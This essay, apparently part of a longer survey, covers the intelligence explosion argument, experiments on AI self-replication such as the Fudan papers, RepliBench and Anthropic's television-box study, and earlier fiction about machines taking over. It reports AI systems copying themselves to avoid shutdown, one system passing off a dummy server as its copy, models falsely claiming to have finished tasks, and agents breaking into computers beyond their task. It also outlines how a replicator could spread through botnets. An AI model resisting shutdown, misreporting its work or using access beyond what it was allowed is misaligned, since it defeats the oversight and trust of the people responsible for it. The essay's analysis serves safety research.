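"Unquestionably" was much too strong, because an endless series of improvements is not enough to establish premise 5. Suppose the second machine is 10% more capable than the first, the third is 5% more capable than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one forever, but none is as much as 22% more capable than the first.

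Good's dates were wrong too. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good. These misses are a reason to distrust his timing, but they are little evidence for or against premises 4 to 6, because nobody had yet built the first machine.

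### Good's explosion and von Neumann's threshold

Good's argument resembles von Neumann's conjecture about a complexity threshold. Both men imagined a level past which products surpass their makers, and they used some of the same words. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes von Neumann's remark that above a "critical size" the process of building, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

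Von Neumann and Good differed over how a machine could produce a better one. The offspring of von Neumann's machine improve only when a random change to the tape happens to help them. Good's machine has to identify what to change, or at least recognise a better design. Good listed this as an advantage, since natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", while people can control artificial selection intelligently.

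Ashby's arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an improvement requires 20 binary choices to be right at once, and getting only some of them right doesn't help. A blind mutation has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. A designer who understands the problem well enough to settle each choice separately needs at most 40 tests. If the choices can't be separated, the designer loses most of this advantage and may have to search almost as blindly as evolution.

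Design and selection also favor different traits. In von Neumann's scheme, traits that help machines reproduce persist in a lineage, whether or not anybody wants them. In Good's, the designers keep whatever serves their aim, so a mistake in the aim can carry over to every later machine. Good's machine doesn't need to reproduce, since it could stay in one laboratory and design a successor that looked nothing like it.

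Many current systems combine the two methods, as Ashby's amplifier did. Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an AI agent rewrites the program around its language model and keeps an archive of versions. The model proposes changes that are informed guesses at what might help, and a version counts as better if it scores higher on benchmarks that people chose.

### From singularity to superintelligence

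In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence, but noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

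Vinge also thought Good had not taken his argument far enough. In Vinge's view, a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge preferred a route closer to Ashby's, in which computers make people more intelligent, though he did not think this was safe either.

Later writers treated the two ideas as one. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that "singularity" is a later name for Good's explosion, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list von Neumann beside Good among earlier writers on the subject. This oversimplifies the history. Von Neumann conjectured about automata that build more complicated automata, and he discussed accelerating technology in a conversation, but Ulam's memoir doesn't show that he connected them.

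Neither Good nor Vinge explained in much detail why a machine would try to improve itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to explain it in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract it. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess would win more games with a better chess program, so it has a reason to improve itself. More computers would help too, which gives it a reason to acquire resources. It also can't win if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

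Omohundro argued that such a machine would also protect its goals. A book-lover would refuse an arsonist's offer to rewrite his mind so that he enjoyed burning books, because his future self would destroy what he loves now. Protecting its goals would be one of the machine's "subsidiary intentions", Samuel's term for intentions worked out from a goal that the programmer supplied. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from competition for scarce resources and does not require malice.

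Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that pursues a goal consistently and plans far enough ahead to predict that more computers would help. It doesn't apply to a chess program that only chooses the next move, however well it plays. Even where the argument applies, it shows only that the machine would have some reason to do these things. Other goals it was trained to pursue might outweigh that reason.

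In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these arguments and considered how fast an explosion might be. He wrote the rate at which a machine's intelligence increases as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the machine supplies most of it. After that, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, which is positive feedback. But improvement can still slow down if recalcitrance rises fast enough.

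### A model of the growth

The essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* observed that nobody had formally modelled smarter agencies that produce even smarter ones. A very simple model can at least show what the argument depends on. Let I be the machine's intelligence, measured as a multiple of its starting level, and suppose that

dI/dt = cIᵏ, with I(0) = 1 and c = 0.1 a year.

At the start, the machine improves at 10% a year. The exponent k determines how the speed of improvement changes as the machine gets more intelligent. When I doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2ᵏ, so it rises by about 41% if k = 0.5, doubles if k = 1, and quadruples if k = 2.

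For k = 1 the solution is I = e^(0.1t), which is ordinary exponential growth, like money at compound interest. For any other k it is

I = [1 + (1 − k) × 0.1t]^(1/(1 − k))

With k = 0.5, this becomes (1 + 0.05t)². With k = 2, it becomes 1/(1 − 0.1t), whose denominator reaches zero after ten years.

| k | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
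| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no finite value |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last entry means only that the model must have failed by then. Any k above 1 eventually gives an infinite value, and with k = 1.1 this takes 100 years.

In Bostrom's terms, suppose the machine does all the work, so optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1. If each improvement gets harder in proportion to the square root of I, k is 0.5. To get k = 2, improvements would have to become easier at the same rate as the machine became more intelligent, or the effort would have to grow much faster than I. That could happen for a while, perhaps because the machine earned enough money to run many more copies of itself, but it's a strong assumption about the long run.

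Diminishing returns tend to lower k, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. A shortage of computing power also tends to lower it. Getting twice as good at designing experiments doesn't give an AI system twice as many chips to run them on, and building a chip factory takes years.

Experiments also take time that a more capable machine can't always shorten. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and writing code and four for running experiments. A machine that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast would finish in 4.6 weeks, only about 2.2 times as fast overall. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would be just 2.5 times as fast. A better researcher might also shorten the four weeks by choosing more informative experiments, but few people would expect that time to fall to zero.

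A deeper weakness of the model is that intelligence has no natural unit. If k = 1, the logarithm of I rises by 0.1 every year. Someone who measured intelligence by that logarithm would report steady progress without acceleration, though the machines would be the same. So k is meaningful only for a quantity that matters in its own right, such as how long a given piece of research takes.

It's also hard to measure k early. After ten years, the machines with k = 1 and k = 1.1 differ by only about 5%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI capability. After 50 years, the first has reached 148 times its starting level and the second 1,024 times. So a trend that has fit exponential growth very well so far can still lead to quite different futures.

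### Does a machine have to understand itself?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a machine's ability to improve itself may depend on a threshold like von Neumann's. Von Neumann's machine has to carry a description of itself to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI system similarly has to be able to simulate itself to keep improving without help, and they call this the introspection threshold.

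Their construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can compute with its own text. The computation they choose runs a program for at most T steps, evaluates the result, and then produces a modified version of the program's text. The theorem guarantees that some program does all this to itself, and so outputs its own successor. The limit of T steps is necessary because some programs never stop, and a simulation of one would never stop either.

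Zhang and colleagues then prove that a series of modifications can turn a program of this kind into any other program, including one with a different method of modification. They also prove that a self-contained program that can modify every part of itself must contain a description of itself and something that can read that description. Finally, they prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a modification is an improvement.

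These theorems are about modification, and the programs a machine can reach include all the worse ones. One of the lemmas behind them uses a procedure that lists every possible text in order and accepts each one, so better programs are within reach in the same sense that every good novel is within reach of someone typing at random. The difficulty is in choosing among the programs, which is what Ashby meant by intelligence.

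Good's argument also doesn't seem to require a machine to have a complete description of itself. Von Neumann's machine needs one because it has to build another machine like itself. An AI system can help design a successor without simulating itself, just as engineers build better computers without a complete description of their own brains. Zhang and colleagues state the requirement only for a self-contained program that can modify all of itself, so a system that doesn't meet it can still take part in self-improvement.

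They cite other people's experiments as evidence that present systems fall short. Language models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, they often fail to correct errors in their reasoning, and revision can make the answers worse. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the data gradually lose variety, a problem known as model collapse.

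These findings count against the idea that a model can improve indefinitely by only thinking about its own answers. They're weaker evidence for the threshold, because a lack of reliable feedback would explain most of them as well. A program that writes code can run tests to find out what works, whether or not it has a model of itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. They treat the claim that current models are below the threshold as a judgement about their architecture, not something the theorems prove.

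Their practical conclusion is better supported. If a program can rewrite all of its own text, it can also rewrite any safety rule in that text. The rule therefore has to be enforced by something the program can't modify, such as a separate computer or a person who approves each change.

### Which parts of themselves can AI systems improve?

Several recent systems modify parts of themselves. Zhang and colleagues sort them by what changes. In the simplest, such as Self-Refine, a language model criticises and revises its own answer, so only the text it works from changes. Others build up a library of skills or tools, and GENOME adjusts model weights using methods borrowed from evolution. The Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the program around their language model but leave the model itself unchanged, although it supplies the ideas for the changes.

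They also use a scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the bottom, a program changes its own code without getting any better, as some computer viruses do. In the middle, it gets better by a fixed method, with diminishing returns. At the top, it improves its ability to improve, which is Good's type II learning. Zhang and colleagues put nearly all present systems in the middle and write that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top. The line between the middle and the top is hard to draw for an agent that rewrites its surrounding program, because that program also organises the rewriting.

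A system that modifies itself also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Working systems rely on tests and statistical estimates instead. One of them, the Huxley Gödel Machine, estimates how well a version's descendants will perform in the long run. This estimate is closer to what premise 5 requires than a single test score is, because a version that scores well now may be a poor starting point for later ones.

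Even a system that does much of the work of AI research may not speed it up by much. If it instantly does work that used to take a quarter of a laboratory's time, the laboratory works only a third faster. The system would have to take over half the work to double the pace. The gain could be larger if the system also took on projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if people spent a lot of time checking its results. The share of research that AI does is therefore a poor guide to k, which depends on how much faster each generation of machines makes progress towards the next.

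## Can AI systems copy themselves without human help?

An AI system can help its developers train a better successor while running only on their computers. Copying itself to someone else's computer takes a different ability, which ordinary programs with no intelligence have had for decades.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then connected perhaps 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Morris wanted to show how poor the network's security was. His worm didn't delete anything, and he meant it to use so little of each computer's time that nobody would notice.

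Too many copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each new copy checked whether another was already there. An administrator could have kept the worm out by programming a computer to report a copy falsely. To get round this, Morris had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check. A computer that reported a copy 70 times would gain ten extra copies, all running at once and searching for more computers to infect. Within hours, computers at universities and military sites had slowed drastically. People usually say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, though that figure began as a rough guess.

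When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Administrators had to disconnect their computers and work out what the program did. Morris lost control of a program he had written and understood because he had chosen one number badly and couldn't correct it in time.

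### Why no scanner catches every virus

Unlike a worm, a virus attaches itself to other programs. In 1984 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student in California, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He had tested one on a university computer the year before. In each of five trials, it gave him full control of the system within an hour.

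Cohen's proof that every detector must misjudge some program applies to viruses of this kind. For any detector, somebody can write a program, P, that runs the detector on P's own text and infects another program only if the result is "not a virus". Adding a rule that recognises P doesn't solve the problem, because the same method produces a new program that defeats the improved detector.

A virus detector can avoid either missed viruses or false alarms by accepting more of the other. One that flags every program able to change another program would never miss a virus, but it would flag every software installer too. A detector that runs each program for a minute in a sealed-off computer, and reports only the infections that occur, would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss a virus that waits two minutes before spreading. Cohen concluded that the only sure protection was to limit what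 programs can share with one another, which also makes computers much less useful.

The proof doesn't prevent anyone from finding out what a particular program can do. Researchers have mostly done this with AI systems by telling a system to copy itself, or to do part of the job, and watching what happens.

### What an AI system would have to do

Morris's worm was small enough to send over the slow connections of 1988, and any computer of the right type could run it. By contrast, an AI model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed.

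*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four parts. The system has to obtain resources, meaning money or computers. It has to get a copy of its own weights, which a company may protect. It has to install and run those weights and the surrounding program on the new computer. Finally, it has to persist, which means keeping its access to that computer and avoiding people trying to shut it down.

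How hard it is for an AI system to copy itself depends partly on whether its model's weights are public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a system built on one doesn't have to steal them. A system built on a closed model can copy its surrounding program to another computer, but the copy will still send its questions to the company's servers. If the company switches off those servers, the original and the copy both stop.

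Researchers began testing for these abilities in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called them "autonomous replication and adaptation". They included adaptation because a system loose on the Internet would also have to deal with problems nobody had prepared it for. The group, which later became METR, built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, though they made some progress on harder ones. The researchers warned that their tests were not good enough to rule out the full ability in near-future models.

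### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They put each model in an agent program that could run commands and told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end and could carry on without the original.

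The Qwen system succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Llama system in five. With so few trials, these results are compatible with long-run success rates anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen and from 19% to 81% for Llama. In one of the odder failures, the system killed the server running its own model after inferring that another process was in its way. In another, the Llama system started a dummy server and passed it off as the one running the copy's model.

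The task was easier than the paper's title suggests. The agent started in a folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with enough chips for two copies. It had to work out how the parts fitted together and start them again, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. It didn't need to find, break into or pay for a computer, or to hide. The researchers say an earlier attempt worked between two machines on a local network, and that they moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

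Pan and colleagues also describe a system that avoided being shut down by copying itself first, which it did because they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered it to replicate. A chain of copies formed because they had told the system to pass the instruction on. These trials show what someone with bad intentions could set up, but they give no reason to think that a model would do it unprompted.

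In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) made the test harder and tried it on 32 models. Each system now had to copy itself to a separate target device, which was an isolated environment on the same physical server. It had to get through a login, find and install missing software, transfer the weights, and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this at least once. The smallest of them had 14 billion weights and succeeded in 10% of its trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. No model scoring below 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded.

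This second paper also reports cases in which a system copied itself without being asked. While working on an unrelated task, it found signs that people intended to shut it down, and replicated to keep pursuing a long-term goal. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, and it matters more than the copying itself. But the researchers had constructed the situation to see whether this could happen, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

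Both papers are open to the objection that somebody could put a language model inside an ordinary worm, which would then spread a working AI system without the model doing anything. This might not count under the 2025 paper's definition, which requires the AI system itself to create the copy, but the danger would be much the same. It therefore makes little sense to treat copying as what makes a safe system dangerous. An AI model could help a worm get past obstacles the worm's author didn't foresee, but the Fudan tests included few such obstacles.

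### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench instead tests the parts of the job one at a time, including those the Fudan team supplied. In one of its 20 task families, a model has to create an account with a company that rents out computers. In another, it has to get weights past security measures. In a third, called recursive replication, it has to make a copy that can itself make a copy. Von Neumann's machine had to meet the same condition, because otherwise the copying would stop after one generation.

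The best model tested in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when p is about 6.7%. A model that fails 13 times out of 14 could therefore score above 50%. This generous standard is appropriate for a warning, since a program that can try again needs only one success, but it is less appropriate if the first failure alerts somebody.

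The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement reports that the models could use the websites of computer-rental companies and handle cryptocurrency, but failed completely at the identity checks that banks require. They also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running and getting past the more realistic defences around model weights. Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished without doing anything, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

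Scores on RepliBench have risen quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute compared models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Those figures are averages over separate tasks, but a system must complete the tasks in sequence to replicate. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. In the actual tests, models also did best at the early stages, getting money and computers, and worst at installing themselves on a new computer and staying there. Even with a high average score, a system will rarely replicate if it nearly always fails one step.

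The tasks are also simpler than what a system would have to do on the Internet, where it would need to stay unnoticed. The institute holds that a model that can't do the individual tasks probably can't replicate itself, though one that can do them might still fail. AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model would try to replicate on its own. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that the institute had not yet found evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

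In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, reported that AI models sometimes succeeded when it told them to break into other computers and copy themselves there. The researchers had made the target computers vulnerable on purpose, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

### Anthropic's television boxes

A large model would have trouble spreading unseen even if it could break into every computer it found. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every break-in would be very noticeable. Each new computer would also need powerful chips, and most of those are in monitored data centres.

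On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of how a replicator might avoid both problems. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, considered cheap household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, that are always connected to the Internet and often have almost no security. Criminals already hijack large numbers of these devices to form botnets, which are networks of computers under someone else's control. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might use a botnet to take over "the entire internet".

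Zhou and Freeman first tested whether such devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), they divided one of Google's open-weight Gemma models, with 26 billion weights, among the boxes, putting two layers on each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a 300-token answer would take nearly 13 minutes. That is too slow to be useful to a person, but it might be fast enough for a program that can run for weeks.

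The researchers also tested whether models could set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types of device. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. Von Neumann's machines lacked this kind of inheritance, in which the offspring receives what its parent learned as well as a copy of the design. Setup was very slow, though, and would take the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150.

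The best-known result came from a separate experiment on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full cycle of finding a device, gaining access to it, and installing and starting a model there. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model tested completed the cycle, but models stronger than GLM-5.2 also did, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

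This experiment was much less like a household than it sounds. The researchers left the devices unlocked, so breaking in was trivial, and they called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2 also never copied itself. As Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, points out, no television box could hold a model that big. GLM-5.2 worked from a separate server, and what it put on the eight devices was a much smaller model, a version of Llama.

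In von Neumann's terms, GLM-5.2 acted as a constructor that builds pumps. It made eight working machines, none of which was another GLM-5.2. The test also had a central point, the server, which somebody could have switched off. Anthropic warns that a replicator would be hard to stop because it has no central point, but this warning applies to a future system in which the small models do the planning themselves.

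Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The smallest models that can complete the whole copying cycle are still too large for those devices.

### The forecast and its critics

Anthropic expects that gap to close soon. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports its forecast that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Systems that carry their own weights from device to device would follow soon afterwards.

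The condition is reasonable, since small models have regularly caught up with larger ones from about a year earlier. But the forecast is mainly about when a small model will match what GLM-5.2 can do now, and GLM-5.2 passed its test on unlocked devices. If a small model passes the same test in December, it will still have to get into devices in the real world, where some are locked, and keep running while owners unplug them and criminals compete for them.

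Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026) and said that running a small model on cheap televisions didn't amount to a security crisis. He is right about the present, and Anthropic's own caveats support him. But the warning was about what will happen when small models improve, which those caveats don't settle.

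Other specialists took that possibility more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely it is. At the end of October, *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) described the threat as "less novel than it seems".

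A botnet called Kimwolf gives some idea of the scale. It has infected about two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model Anthropic tested. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that all of them together would have no more computing power than about 40 data-centre AI chips. The copies would therefore be very slow, and the botnet would be a poor way to get the computing power to train or run a powerful model. The copies could still send spam or look for more devices to infect, as botnets already do.

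Whether such a population grows depends on how fast it spreads and how fast people clean up devices. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures from Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016. When Internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who got no notification. Suppose a replicator doubles every five days unchecked, which would fit Anthropic's guess of a doubling time of days. In 14 days it would grow about sevenfold. Removing 92% over the same period would leave 0.56 times the original number, so the population would die out, while removing 74% would leave 1.8 times the original number, so it would keep growing. This calculation assumes that the new program is as easy to remove as Mirai was, which may be too optimistic for one that can adapt. But it does suggest that people may be able to limit the spread even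 without an off switch.

### What did the model do, and what did the network supply?

Ashby's point that reproduction belongs to a form and its environment together is a useful check on claims that an AI system copied "itself".

| Case | What the program or model did | What people or the network supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Found computers, broke in, copied itself and started the copy | Thousands of running computers with the same weaknesses |
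| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Worked out how to start a second copy, and started it | The instruction, code, weights and a machine with room for both |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Installed missing software on a target, moved its weights there and started a copy | The instruction, code, weights and a target it could reach |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Some of the separate parts of replication | Simplified tasks, often with simulated companies and services |
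| Anthropic's 15 boxes | Produced text, slowly | The boxes, and researchers who connected them |
| Anthropic's eight devices | Found devices and installed a smaller model on each | Unlocked devices, and a separate server for the controlling model |

The Morris worm is the simplest program in the table and the only one that went through the whole cycle uninvited on a real network. It could do so because it needed so little. An AI system needs more memory, chips and electricity, but it can cope with a wider range of environments. Anthropic's study is important mainly because it shows that the memory requirement is lower than many people had assumed.

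In most of these experiments, the researchers also told the systems to replicate, and a system that can follow that order may never replicate without it. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on this, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers even though they recognised that this was outside their task. A criminal who wants a better worm could also give the order, even if the model would never have replicated on its own.

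### Red lines and company rules

People wrote rules about self-reproducing AI well before any system could pass these tests. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Both Fudan papers describe the principles as warning that these abilities are enough for AI to outsmart humanity. The principle doesn't include that prediction, and it permits self-replicating systems as long as people control them.

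A statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024 includes a stricter red line, that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so AI-led AI research could cross the line without any copying. What GLM-5.2 did on the eight devices wouldn't clearly cross it, because the models it installed were much weaker than itself.

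The Beijing red line is hard to apply because it forbids an ability, whereas the Asilomar principle asks for precautions. Almost any agent that can type commands can copy files, and an open-weight model can run on any suitable computer that somebody gives it. Taken literally, the red line probably forbids many systems that people already use, and the Fudan team's claim that AI has crossed it depends on this reading. A narrower reading would forbid only systems that can spread despite determined efforts to stop them, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a system.

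Pan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all put self-replication at the highest level of risk. Each company did feature it prominently in the first version of its safety framework, the document in which it promises stricter precautions once a model reaches certain abilities. All three have since given it less prominence.

| Company | First version | Later change |
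|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, early signs of the ability to self-replicate, meaning a 50% success rate on a set of tests, called for stricter safeguards. | In October 2024, Anthropic substituted a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it led to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards. |
| OpenAI | In 2023, a model reached the "critical" level if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. | In April 2025, OpenAI made autonomous replication and adaptation a research category, for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. |
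| Google DeepMind | In 2024, one critical level covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. | In February 2025, DeepMind dropped this level and kept others for hacking and AI research. Its September 2025 version did not bring it back. |

The website Live in the Future has compared these changes with the test results. It says that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from early 2026, dropped self-replication entirely, and argues that the companies relaxed their rules just as the ability appeared. But Anthropic had replaced its original threshold before the first Fudan paper came out.

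One argument for the change is that replication by itself does little harm. A weak model that spreads is mostly a nuisance. The danger comes from what the copies can do, and the companies still have thresholds for hacking and for AI research. A model good enough at hacking to spread through well-defended networks would probably reach the hacking threshold first.

Anthropic's own October study weakens this case. The replicator it describes would live on devices with hardly any defences, so it wouldn't need expert hacking skills and could be too weak a model to trigger any of the other thresholds. Its spread would also be hard to reverse, which is a good reason to treat replication separately from harms that end when a company switches off a server.

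Restoring the old thresholds would help only with models that the three companies control. GLM-5.2 belongs to none of them, and although Gemma is Google's, anyone who has downloaded its weights can run it on whatever devices they like. Internet providers and the makers of cheap television boxes could do more about that than an AI company's safety framework could, the providers by quarantining infected customers and the manufacturers by locking devices at the factory.

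## Did worries about autonomous AI come from cybernetics?

The fear behind the red lines is older than computers. Within a few years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, English writers were imagining machines that would multiply and take over, so a present-day warning that resembles Wiener's may not have been influenced by him.

Similar ideas can arise independently. In a paper for a Cambridge debating society around 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, described a machine whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. It would learn from the good and bad results of its actions, and it might "make others like itself", with small variations for natural selection to act on. Marshall had described feedback, self-reproduction and heritable change about eighty years before Wiener's book. But Taylor and Dorin report in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that the paper was not published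 until 1994, so Wiener and von Neumann are unlikely to have heard of it.

Better evidence of influence would be a citation, people or institutions in common, or a borrowed concept so specific that two writers would probably not think of it independently. Even these can mislead, because authors often cite a famous predecessor whom they read after making up their minds, and colleagues can reject each other's ideas. It also helps to ask whether the later work would have been different without the earlier one.

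### How Butler's machines breed

Samuel Butler was running a sheep farm in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. He noticed that machines had developed much faster than animals or plants, and suggested that people were creating their own successors and would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would still need people to feed them, mend them and produce their offspring. Even so, he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

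In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, Butler answered the obvious objection that machines don't have offspring. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", an Erewhonian writer points out that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. The writer argues that people help machines reproduce in the same way. A steam engine doesn't produce little steam engines, but machines help to make nearly all other machines. Butler compared them to an ant colony, in which only some members breed. Zuse's workshop of machine tools, almost a century later, also reproduces collectively.

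The argument is strongest on economics. People put work and money into the machines that serve them best, so those machines multiply and improve, and each owner gains by taking part. Eventually people can't live without the machines. This can happen even if nobody decides to hand over control and the machines neither want it nor think.

Butler's argument is weaker on whether people could still stop building machines. Bees can't decide to stop pollinating clover, but people can refuse to build a machine, as the Erewhonians did. Butler's machines never resist being switched off. People keep them running because it would be hard to do without them, which is a real difficulty but different from a machine escaping human control. Butler didn't settle on one view. In an 1865 letter to the same newspaper, he treated machines as extra limbs that could improve the people who used them.

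### Robots and magazine stories

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are made of artificial living material, and they do most of the work in the factory that makes them. A scientist there gives some of them the ability to feel pain and irritation. They come to hate people, rise up and surround the factory. The robots will die out without the secret formula for the living material, so the people inside think they can bargain with it, but one of them has already burned it.

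The plot of Čapek's play depends on a written description that machines need to make more of themselves, almost thirty years before von Neumann lectured on the subject. Unlike von Neumann, though, Čapek never explains how a machine could read the description, copy it and pass it on.

Čapek's robots take over because they resent people, while Butler's machines take over because people find them useful. Wiener feared a machine that carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. These are three different fears, and a writer who shares one of them did not necessarily get it from someone who held another.

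Other stories came even closer to later arguments about AI. Taylor and Dorin describe these among many others:

| Story | What the machines do | Later idea that it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | A worldwide machine feeds everyone and repairs itself, until its repair system breaks down. | Self-maintenance, and human dependence on it |
| S. Fowler Wright, "Automata" (1929) | Machines stop needing people to service them and design their own offspring. | Self-reproduction and self-improvement |
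| John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight off invaders, which leads to several rounds of still better ones. | The intelligence explosion |
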